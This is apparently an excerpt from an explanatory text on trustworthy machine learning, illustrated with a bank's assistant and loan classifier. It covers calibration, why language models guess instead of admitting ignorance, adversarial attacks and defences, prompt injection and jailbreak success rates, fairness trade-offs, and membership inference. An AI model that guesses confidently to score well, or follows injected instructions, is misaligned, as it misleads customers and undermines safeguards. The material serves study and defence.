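Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised their six models' average accuracy on a multiple-choice test by about five percentage points, but also raised their expected calibration error from about 0.06 to 0.22. The chat format accounted for only a small part of the increase in error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the worse calibration to developers optimising accuracy and mostly not checking calibration. The damage doesn't seem inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.6 has also been through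 post-training and its stated probabilities were about as good as the volunteer's.

### Why models guess

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues explain that facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many never appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of them wrong.

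Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most benchmarks give that reply zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing an unknown birthday at least has a one in 365 chance of earning credit, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave little. Because developers choose models partly by these scores, they end up with models that guess.

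The proposed remedy is to subtract *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and state this in the question. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *t*. For *t* = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. The bank's assistant, with 360 right answers and 40 wrong ones, would score 360 − 120 = 240. A rival that got 340 right and 10 wrong and declined 50 would score 340 − 30 = 310, despite its lower accuracy.

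*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, tested four leading models of the time on 4,326 difficult factual questions. It also evaluated a check in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below were calculated from rounded scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
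|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the fourth, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. When the instructions announced a penalty of 3 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models have replaced all four, and few customers ask such obscure questions, so the bank shouldn't expect similar error rates.

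*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the original argument names two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for hiding it, but includes no experiment to separate them. A result in the *Nature* version helps a little. GPT-5-mini normally declined 63% of the questions, answering 16% correctly and 21% wrongly. When told to make its best guess every time, it answered 22% correctly and 77% wrongly. Its knowledge hadn't changed, so the extra errors came from the instruction to guess. This shows the effect of incentives on a finished model, but not their effect during training.

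Leaderboards also seem to have less power over developers than the argument implies. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than the earlier o4-mini, which answered 21% of the questions correctly but 77% incorrectly.

Others think that no change in scoring could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no LLM can agree with the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could avoid hallucination by looking up answers to a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right, because the proof seems to count any failure to give the true answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know". A customer asking about a fee would much rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong amount.

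A more practical difficulty is training a model to decline only when it should. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only right answers raised accuracy but stopped a model from declining at all, as the argument predicts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave the same reward for admitting uncertainty as for a right answer. A model could earn the full reward under that rule by never answering, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, declined 55.2% of one question set and 27.5% of another, mostly questions it would have got wrong. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how penalties for errors can also make training collapse. If every reply the model tries is "I don't know", all of them earn the same reward, and the training has no better reply to move towards.

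Finally, users may not want a model that declines to answer. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that consumers expect confident answers and that working out whether to answer takes extra computing. It accepts that the expense is justified in some fields, and banking is probably one of them. If passing a question to a member of staff costs the bank £5 and quoting a wrong fee costs it £200, the assistant should answer only when the chance of an error is below 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%.

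## Adversarial robustness

The error rates so far assume that nobody is trying to make the bank's systems fail. Suppose the loan classifier wrongly approves one odd kind of application that turns up once in a million. Honest applicants would hardly ever trigger the fault, but a fraudster who found it could submit that kind of application every day under different names. Ordinary tests measure average performance, so they can miss the rare failures that an attacker looks for. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti et al., 2022), a survey of 380 papers, separates natural robustness, which concerns accidents such as noise in a photograph or distribution shift, from *adversarial robustness*, a model's ability to cope with inputs that someone has altered to make it fail.

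### The worst input nearby

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Cresswell defines it as the worst input within a small distance of a real one:

x† = argmax L(θ; x′, y), over all x′ within distance ε of x

Here *x* is the real input, *y* its correct label and *θ* the model's parameters. *L* is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and argmax gives the *x*′ that maximizes it. Researchers usually measure distance either by the largest change to any single component of *x* or by the straight-line distance, which combines all the changes.

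Attacks are limited to a small distance from the original input so that the right answer stays the same. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after an invisible change. Distance is a less reliable guide for loan applications. An applicant who pays off a credit card lowers her risk score, but the lower score is correct because she has become a better risk. If she splits one debt into two because the formula rewards it, her score falls even though she is the same risk as before. The bank would have to define the allowed changes as those applicants can make without becoming more likely to repay.

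*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why tiny changes to a model's inputs can be enough to change its output. For example, a model might multiply each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results to get a score. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.05 raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others, so each change moves the score in the same direction by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Together they move it by 0.5. In general, the shift is the size of the change times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs.

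Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by only about 0.016. A model can therefore handle random noise well and still be easy to attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried such an attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. Neural networks respond nearly linearly to small input changes, and the same method worked on them too.

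With 20 inputs instead of 1,000, the shift would be only 0.01. A short loan form is probably more vulnerable to one large lie about income than to many invisible changes.

### Training on attacks

The best-tested defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

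min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches the set *S* of allowed changes for the change *δ* that increases the loss on a training example the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on the altered examples, keeping their original labels. Each adjustment changes which *δ* is most harmful, so training has to keep repeating the search.

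The search for adversarial examples starts from a random point within the allowed distance of each original input. Each step moves the input slightly in a direction that raises the loss, then pulls it back if it has moved too far. With ten steps per search, training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

Adding random noise to the training data takes less computation than adversarial training but hardly helps. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Networks trained with noise misclassified 86% to 90%, while one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

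In practice, the inner search finds a bad change that may not be the worst. If it always found the worst, a low loss would prove that no allowed change could fool the model on its training cases. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and reached much the same loss every time, which is good evidence that much worse changes are hard to find with this kind of search. This result isn't proof that none exist, and it doesn't cover changes outside *S*, such as rotating the picture.

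### How robust image classifiers are now

Most of this research uses small photographs, because they are easy to attack and to score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, with ordinary models. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each of three image sets when the attacker may change every colour value by a few levels out of 255.

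| Images | Levels allowed | Robust model, under attack | Robust model, ordinary images | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may be slightly out of date. Mądry and colleagues' best network got 46% on CIFAR-10 under attack in 2017, so there has been real progress. Ordinary models do far worse. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that an attacker can often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing. But a defended model is still not secure if an attacker can fool it on one tiny picture in four.

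More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes and extrapolated from the results to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. A better training method could make this forecast wrong.

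People shown the attacked images also got about 90% right. In roughly one image in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that its label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but it suggests that a score of 100% is undesirable, because a model with that score would label some pictures as horses when people no longer saw a horse in them.

### Why published defences failed

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. Early researchers often tested their own defences with attacks that favoured those defences, and later researchers broke most of them with stronger attacks. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack and used it to re-test more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the reported accuracy under attack was more than ten percentage points too high for many of these models.

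A common reason tests overstate robustness is that a defence can obstruct the search for adversarial examples without removing them. Suppose the supplier of a bank's application-scoring model rounds every score to the nearest ten points. A small change to an application then usually leaves the score the same, so a search guided by small changes in the score finds nothing. The supplier might report this as robustness, but the applications that fool the model still exist. An attacker may not need the score at all, because examples built against one model often fool others.

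A fair test is *adaptive*, meaning that the tester knows how the defence works and designs an attack to defeat it. If a supplier says its classifier withstood a standard set of attacks, the bank should ask who tried to break it, how long they spent and whether they knew about the defence.

### Guarantees

Some researchers try to escape this cycle by proving that no small change can alter a model's answer. The most widely used method is *randomised smoothing*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier, run it on many copies of an image with random noise added, and output the most common label. If a share *p* of noisy copies get that label, and *p* is above one half, then no change smaller than *R* can alter the output:

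R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The noise has standard deviation *σ*, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. With *σ* = 0.5, *R* is about 0.64 when *p* = 90% and about 1.16 when *p* = 99%.

The proof uses the fact that noisy copies of an image look much like noisy copies of a slightly altered one, so the vote can't change much between them. Cohen and colleagues show that when an attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the classifier that loses the most votes has a flat boundary between labels, perpendicular to the change. Its winning share falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *R*. Every other classifier with the same *p* keeps at least this share, so the guarantee holds for any network.

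The guarantee is only that the label won't change, so a wrong label can be guaranteed too. It also depends on estimating *p* from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds per image on the hardware of the time and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. On ImageNet, their classifier's label was both correct and guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of images, and within a distance of 3 for 12%.

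Even a distance of 1 is small. An attacker who spread it evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in an ImageNet picture could change each value by about two-thirds of one level, whereas the leaderboard allows four levels. Proved and tested robustness are therefore hard to compare directly, and the proofs usually cover much weaker attacks than the tests do.

Later work has eased some of the costs:

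- More noise gives guarantees at larger distances but blurs the image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, find that no single noise level works well for both small and large changes, so they predict a suitable level for each image, at about 60% more computation.
- Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid sampling by building a network whose scores can't change faster than its input does. If the top label leads by enough, no small change can overturn it, and one run of the model establishes this. On ImageNet it guarantees correct answers at distance 1 for only 22.4% of images, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues' slower method.
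- Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee. They calibrate a cheap check in much the same way as conformal prediction, so that on average it approves an answer that an attacker has changed for at most 5% of inputs. This cuts about 2,000 model runs per image to 51, and the share of images approved falls from 70% to 56%.

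The 5% is an average over the images people normally submit. An attacker who can also choose which image to start from could pick the ones the system handles badly, so this guarantee suits a system whose users are mostly honest.

### What robustness means for a language model

The definition of an adversarial example doesn't carry over to the bank's assistant. Text has no natural measure of a small change, since adding "not" to a clause reverses its meaning, while a customer can reword a whole question and still ask the same thing. Attackers also have no reason to stay close to an innocent message. Mistaking a cat for a dog is an error only if the altered picture still shows a cat, but a reply that reveals another customer's balance is bad whatever prompted it. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers therefore almost always let attackers enter any text.

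A reply also has no correct label, because whether it does harm depends on its meaning and on who reads it. An explanation of how loan fraud works might help one customer avoid it and another commit it.

An LLM reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. For a bank's assistant, that sequence includes the bank's instructions, the customer's question and any document she attaches. If she asks for a summary of a letter that contains an instruction to the assistant, the model may follow that instruction. This is a *prompt injection*, and the customer may be its victim. In a *jailbreak*, the user herself gets a model to produce something that its developer trained it to refuse.

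An LLM is robust if it keeps to its intended behaviour when the input is hostile. This definition is only as precise as the bank's description of that behaviour. Testers can easily check whether the assistant followed an instruction in a letter to change a customer's address, but it is harder to check whether it "gave harmful advice". An assistant that refused every request would pass any test of harm, so the bank also needs to measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests.

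### Testing language models' defences

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial robustness problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring little real progress. Automated search finds the worst changes to an image better than people do, but skilled people have attacked LLMs more successfully than automated methods have, so LLMs lack a standard automated attack equivalent to AutoAttack for image classifiers. When another LLM judges whether replies are harmful, a defence that filters replies with a similar model can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful replies. Companies also update their systems without notice, so researchers cannot repeat earlier tests.

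Defences for LLMs seem to be repeating the history of image defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published LLM defences with methods adapted to each. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Other researchers are more hopeful. Some argue that invisible changes to photographs were always a toy problem, and that the field seems to have made little progress only because it has moved on to real problems. Some also argue that preventing jailbreaks should be simpler than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain replies altogether. Rando and colleagues respond that the same harmful knowledge can be spread across many replies that each look innocent.

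The strongest reason for optimism is that layers of defence make attacks harder. Suppose a filter on incoming messages, the model's own training and a filter on replies each miss an attack one time in ten. If the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and the bank has probably suspended the account by then. Real layers often fail together, because whatever misleads one may mislead the next, so the true success rate would be higher.

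In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to bypass safeguards on requests about biological weapons rose from about ten minutes to over seven hours.

An attacker's persistence matters as much as skill. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, also from late 2025, reported that in one demanding prompt-injection test, an attacker succeeded about one time in 20 with a single attempt, but about one time in three with ten attempts. Newer models may well do better, but the bank should still ask a supplier for attackers' success rate after many attempts.

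Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users, but warn that outsiders find it harder to test complicated systems whose details are kept secret. They also distinguish between reducing failures on average and securing a system against the worst case, where they see hardly any improvement. Fewer failures may be good enough for most of the assistant's work, since a rude reply does limited damage. For anything serious, the bank's safest course is not to let the assistant move money or open other customers' records, so that an attacker who gets past every layer still gains very little.

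## Fairness

The bank's classifier performs equally for both groups on two measures but not on a third. In each group, half of the people it flags default, and it misses 40% of defaulters. Among people who would repay, however, it wrongly flags 5.2% of group A and 13.2% of group B. Whether the classifier is unfair depends on which of these measures should be equal across groups.

### Which rates should be equal

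*Group fairness* requires a chosen error rate or outcome rate to be equal across groups of people. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the main versions. The table applies them to the bank's 10,000 test cases, in which 8% of group A and 18% of group B defaulted. The *miss rate* is the share of defaulters the classifier fails to flag.

| Criterion | Rate it compares | Group A | Group B |
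|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of applicants flagged | 9.6% | 21.6% |
| Equal error rates | False-positive rate | 5.2% | 13.2% |
| | Miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| Equal precision | Share of flagged people who default | 50% | 50% |

The classifier meets the precision criterion, fails the selection criterion and meets half of the error-rate criterion.

Other definitions concern individuals. *Individual fairness* requires a model to treat similar people similarly, so somebody has to define "similar". *Counterfactual fairness* requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if she had belonged to the other group. This is hard to check because her income and work history might then have differed too.

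### Why the criteria conflict

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who default. Because the base rates differ, the bank can't close the gap in false positives without changing precision or the miss rate in at least one group. Chouldechova proves this with a single equation, derived by counting. Suppose a classifier with precision *v* and miss rate *m* is applied to *N* people with base rate *p*.

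1. Of the *N* people, *pN* default, and the classifier catches (1 − *m*)*pN* of them.
2. A share *v* of its flags are correct, so there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong flags for every correct one, or (1 − *m*)*pN* × (1 − *v*)/*v* in all.
3. The wrong flags all fall on the (1 − *p*)*N* people who repay. Dividing by that number gives the false-positive rate (FPR):

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

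The second term is 1 and the third is 0.6 for both of the bank's groups. Group A's rate is therefore (0.08 ÷ 0.92) × 0.6 = 5.2%, and group B's is (0.18 ÷ 0.82) × 0.6 = 13.2%.

If the bank lowered group B's false-positive rate to 5.2% and kept its precision at 50%, the miss rate in group B would rise from 40% to 76%. If it instead raised group A's false-positive rate to 13.2% and kept the miss rate at 40%, precision in group A would fall to 28%. Only a classifier that never flags a good payer avoids this trade-off, because its false-positive rate is zero in both groups whatever the base rates.

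Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They require the scores to be calibrated within each group, and both groups to have the same average score *d* for defaulters and the same average score *r* for repayers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*, so *pd* + (1 − *p*)*r* = *p*, which rearranges to *r* = (1 − *d*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). If two groups have different base rates but the same *d* and *r*, the equation can hold for both only when *d* is 1 and *r* is 0, meaning that the scores predict perfectly.

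Researchers who studied school and employment tests found conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts this history and proves that if two groups' data differ at all, passing any finite checklist of fairness criteria leaves some other criterion violated. However, the theorem counts every measurable difference between the groups as a violation, including differences that nobody would call unfair.

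### The COMPAS dispute

The modern proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants in US courts from 1 to 10 for risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with their rearrests over the next two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as high risk.

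| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from COMPAS's error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants.

Chouldechova's equation shows how both could be right about the figures. Even if COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for Black defendants as for white ones, Black defendants' higher base rate of reoffending would have raised their false-positive rate to 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The other seven points of their actual 45% rate arose because COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk more readily, including 72% of those who reoffended, compared with 52% of white defendants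 who reoffended.

The base rates are open to dispute too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had assembled its data incorrectly, giving an overall reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake also distorts precision but hardly affects the false-positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A more serious worry is that re-arrest, used as a proxy for reoffending, depends partly on policing, so some of the gap in base rates may come from how police treat Black people and not from how defendants behave.

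### Choosing a criterion

One reply to the impossibility result is that some fairness criteria matter more than others, depending on who bears the error. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a high-risk label adds a fixed time to a defendant's sentence. If it added a year, ProPublica's error rates would mean that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants served about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants, even if the label were equally precise for both groups.

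When a flag brings help, the people harmed are those who needed it but weren't flagged, so the miss rate is the one to compare. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) gives the example of a school that offers tutoring to students whom an algorithm expects to fail. By this reasoning, the bank should compare false-positive rates if a flag means rejection, and miss rates if it means an offer of free debt advice. Lending is more complicated, though, because a loan that someone can't repay may hurt the borrower as well as the bank.

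Another reply is that near equality may be good enough. Bell and colleagues looked for combinations of precision, false-positive rate and miss rate in which each measure differed between two groups by at most 5 percentage points. They found many when the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart, though fewer when the base rates were close to zero. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a method that made selection rates, error rates and precision approximately equal at the same time on the COMPAS data.

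Bell and colleagues' experiments on real data gave more mixed results. In Taiwanese loan records, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they could meet all three criteria however many people they selected. On a Ukrainian exam in German, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, they could never meet all three. They also used the true outcomes to decide whom to select, so their successes prove that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it.

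A gap of a few percentage points can also be large relative to the rates themselves. If the bank flags only its 400 highest scorers, with a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 72% in both groups, the false-positive rates are 1.0% and 2.6%. These are well within 5 points of each other, but a good payer in group B is two and a half times as likely to be flagged. When precision and miss rates are equal across groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates, so moving the threshold won't shrink it. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result is compatible with what Bell and colleagues found, because a tolerance of 5 points is generous when the rates are small.

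### Correcting bias in the data, in training and at the decision

Cresswell describes three points at which developers can intervene. The first is the data, where they can collect more records from an underrepresented group or give its existing records more weight. Deleting the column that records group membership is easier, but other facts, such as a postcode, often stand in for it. Some researchers try to remove every trace of the group from the data. Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, if the groups look the same in the data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, the data can't predict the outcome at all. Partial removal preserves some predictive power.

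During training, developers can add a penalty, so that training minimises

loss + *λ* × gap between groups

where *λ* sets how much accuracy they will give up for a smaller gap. They still have to decide which gap to penalise. Other goals can pull the opposite way, and Cresswell notes that private training and adversarial training both tend to widen accuracy gaps.

The last point at which the bank can intervene is the decision itself. Suppose it raises group B's threshold until the group's false-positive rate is 5.2%. It then wrongly flags 86 good payers instead of 216. If precision in group B rises to 60%, it catches 129 defaulters instead of 216. So 130 more good payers get loans, but so do 87 more people who will default. If a default costs the bank five times as much as a lost customer, the cost of its errors rises from 2,600 to 2,905 units. Two applicants with the same score may also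 get different decisions because of their group, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

Among the people the bank doesn't flag, 3.5% of group A and 9.2% of group B default. The bank might want to equalise this rate across groups as well as precision, so that being flagged or not flagged means the same for everyone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the best rule meeting both demands must depart from the order of risk in every group but one. The bank would have to reject some applicants while lending to riskier people from the same group.

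### When a language model makes the decision

If the bank gave an LLM the same applications and asked it to answer yes or no, all of these criteria would still apply. Auditors rarely know the true outcomes, so they often use a *name-swap test*. They send the model identical applications under names that suggest different races or sexes, and compare the answers. This is a metamorphic test, since the name shouldn't affect the decision. It can detect unequal treatment but not unequal error rates. It also doesn't fully test counterfactual fairness, because it changes only the applicant's name.

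Most of these audits concern hiring, where some governments already require them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which swaps names on résumés, cites a New York City law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, on 24,024 paired job postings each, using a method adapted from economists' studies of real employers. The direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models, and only one model favoured white-sounding names. Models that favoured Black-sounding names also tended to favour women's names. A bank that corrected a newer model for the bias reported in an older one could therefore make the newer model more biased.

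For lending, *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open models on real US mortgage applications, varying whether the home was in a mostly white or a mostly minority neighbourhood. Across 267,936 evaluations, instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes increased them. Across the models, the instructions also widened the gap in how often the stated reason for a rejection was "Other", which an applicant can hardly contest. An audit that counted only approvals would have missed this change in the stated reasons.

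According to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), auditors' choices can affect an audit's result as much as the applicant's race or sex. A bank should therefore repeat an audit with several wordings of the prompt before believing the result.

### When the output is open text

Bias in generated text can be hard to measure. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) swapped the names on 1,073 résumés and collected nearly a million LLM summaries. The summaries differed by name mainly in their evaluative language, not in the facts they took from the résumés. For example, two summaries could both list ten years of experience, but only one might describe the applicant as impressive.

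At least a summary of a résumé has a known subject and purpose. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that the usual definitions of fairness break down for a general-purpose model, which has neither:

- **Group fairness** needs a population on which to compare rates, but people everywhere use the model for everything. Earlier research proved that no useful model can be fair on every population.
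- **Individual fairness** needs a measure of which people are similar, and no single measure suits both a loan and a diagnosis.
- **Counterfactual fairness** needs a causal account of what would change if a person belonged to another group, which researchers struggle to give for even one task.
- **Ignoring group membership** is impossible, because the training text is full of it and models can infer it from how someone writes. Deleting it also damages the text. Gender should be irrelevant to a loan, but it may be essential to medical advice.

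Fair components don't guarantee a fair system either. Two models that are each fair can be unfair together when one feeds its output to the other.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't developed the argument mathematically, that someone may devise a definition suited to LLMs, and that no one yet knows how far a model can satisfy the existing ones. Their conclusion is also narrower than their title suggests, since they recommend testing models for particular uses. The bank can do this because it knows who its customers are and what they ask. It could ask its assistant 200 questions about fees in fluent English, then ask the same questions in the English of someone still learning the language. If the assistant gave the right fee 92% of the time in the first case and 85% in the second, it would fail the standard criterion of equal error rates.

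Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts*, are more optimistic that one definition of fairness can cover both classifiers and LLMs. Under their definition, a fair model's answer should keep its meaning when a protected detail in the prompt changes, such as "he" to "she" in a request for a recommendation letter, unless the difference is legitimate and relevant to the task. Much of the difficulty is then in deciding which differences are legitimate and relevant.

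### Benchmarks that reward ignoring groups

The best-known bias benchmark for LLMs is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions. In one question, a person carrying a new briefcase and a person in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and the model must say which of them couldn't follow the discussion. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Other versions of the question supply the missing fact, to test whether the model still answers according to a stereotype.

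A model can do well on such tests by never distinguishing between groups. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that models should sometimes make such distinctions. For example, the US military draft applies to men and not to women, and an employer that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Google's Gemini failed to make such a distinction in 2024, when it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

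Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. *Difference awareness* is the share of the first half that a model gets right, much like recall. *Contextual awareness* is the share of answers distinguishing between groups that do so correctly, much like precision. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on BBQ and a similar benchmark rarely exceeded 0.75 on either measure. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, which the researchers think depends more on post-training.

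Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. This is strong evidence against assuming that such an instruction can only help.

Half of the benchmarks concern facts, such as what the law permits, and the other half concern values, such as whether employers should make special efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who rejects those values would score the same answers differently. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise against averaging results across the benchmarks.

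Models may score low on difference awareness even when they recognise group differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models default to treating groups equally because it is easier than working out whether a difference matters and what follows from it. They had ten models first decide whether the situation justified treating the groups differently, and then answer. On the value questions, this method produced higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark.

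The gain is less impressive than it looks, because a model that saw relevant differences everywhere would also score well on difference awareness. Separating the two steps didn't always help, either. Correcting a model's first step sometimes left its final answer no better or made it worse.

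## Privacy

An auditor can learn how the bank's classifier treats a group by sending it altered applications. Someone who sends it a neighbour's real details may learn whether that neighbour once borrowed from the bank, which Strobel and Shokri (2022) call indirect leakage in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Passwords and encryption can keep outsiders away from the loan records, but they don't limit what the trained model reveals about those records.

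### Membership inference

The classifier usually fits its training records better than other records. Suppose the neighbour repaid a loan from the bank and the developers trained on his record. The classifier might give him a 3% chance of default, compared with 8% for similar people who never borrowed from the bank. An attacker could take the low score as a sign that he was a customer.

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It is the standard way to measure leakage, and sometimes membership is itself sensitive. If a charity trained a model only on people in debt counselling, anyone who worked out that a person's record was in the training data would learn that the person had been in counselling.

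The attacker has to know what counts as a suspiciously low score. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by training "shadow models" on data resembling the target's. They knew which records each shadow model had trained on, so they could train another model to distinguish outputs for those records from outputs for others. This model also worked on the original target. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reports that a much simpler attack, which classifies a record as part of the training data whenever the model's error on it falls below a threshold, was nearly as accurate. Overfitted models tend to leak most, though overfitting doesn't explain all of the leakage.

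Researchers often summarise an attack by its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect attack scores 1. An attack with a low AUC can still seriously expose a few people, such as the three past borrowers who resemble the self-employed diver. The classifier is more likely to have memorised their records because so few others are similar.

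### Differential privacy

A failed attack is no more proof of safety here than it is for adversarial robustness. As Cresswell explains, privacy researchers therefore rely mainly on *differential privacy*, which limits what any attack could achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

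Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

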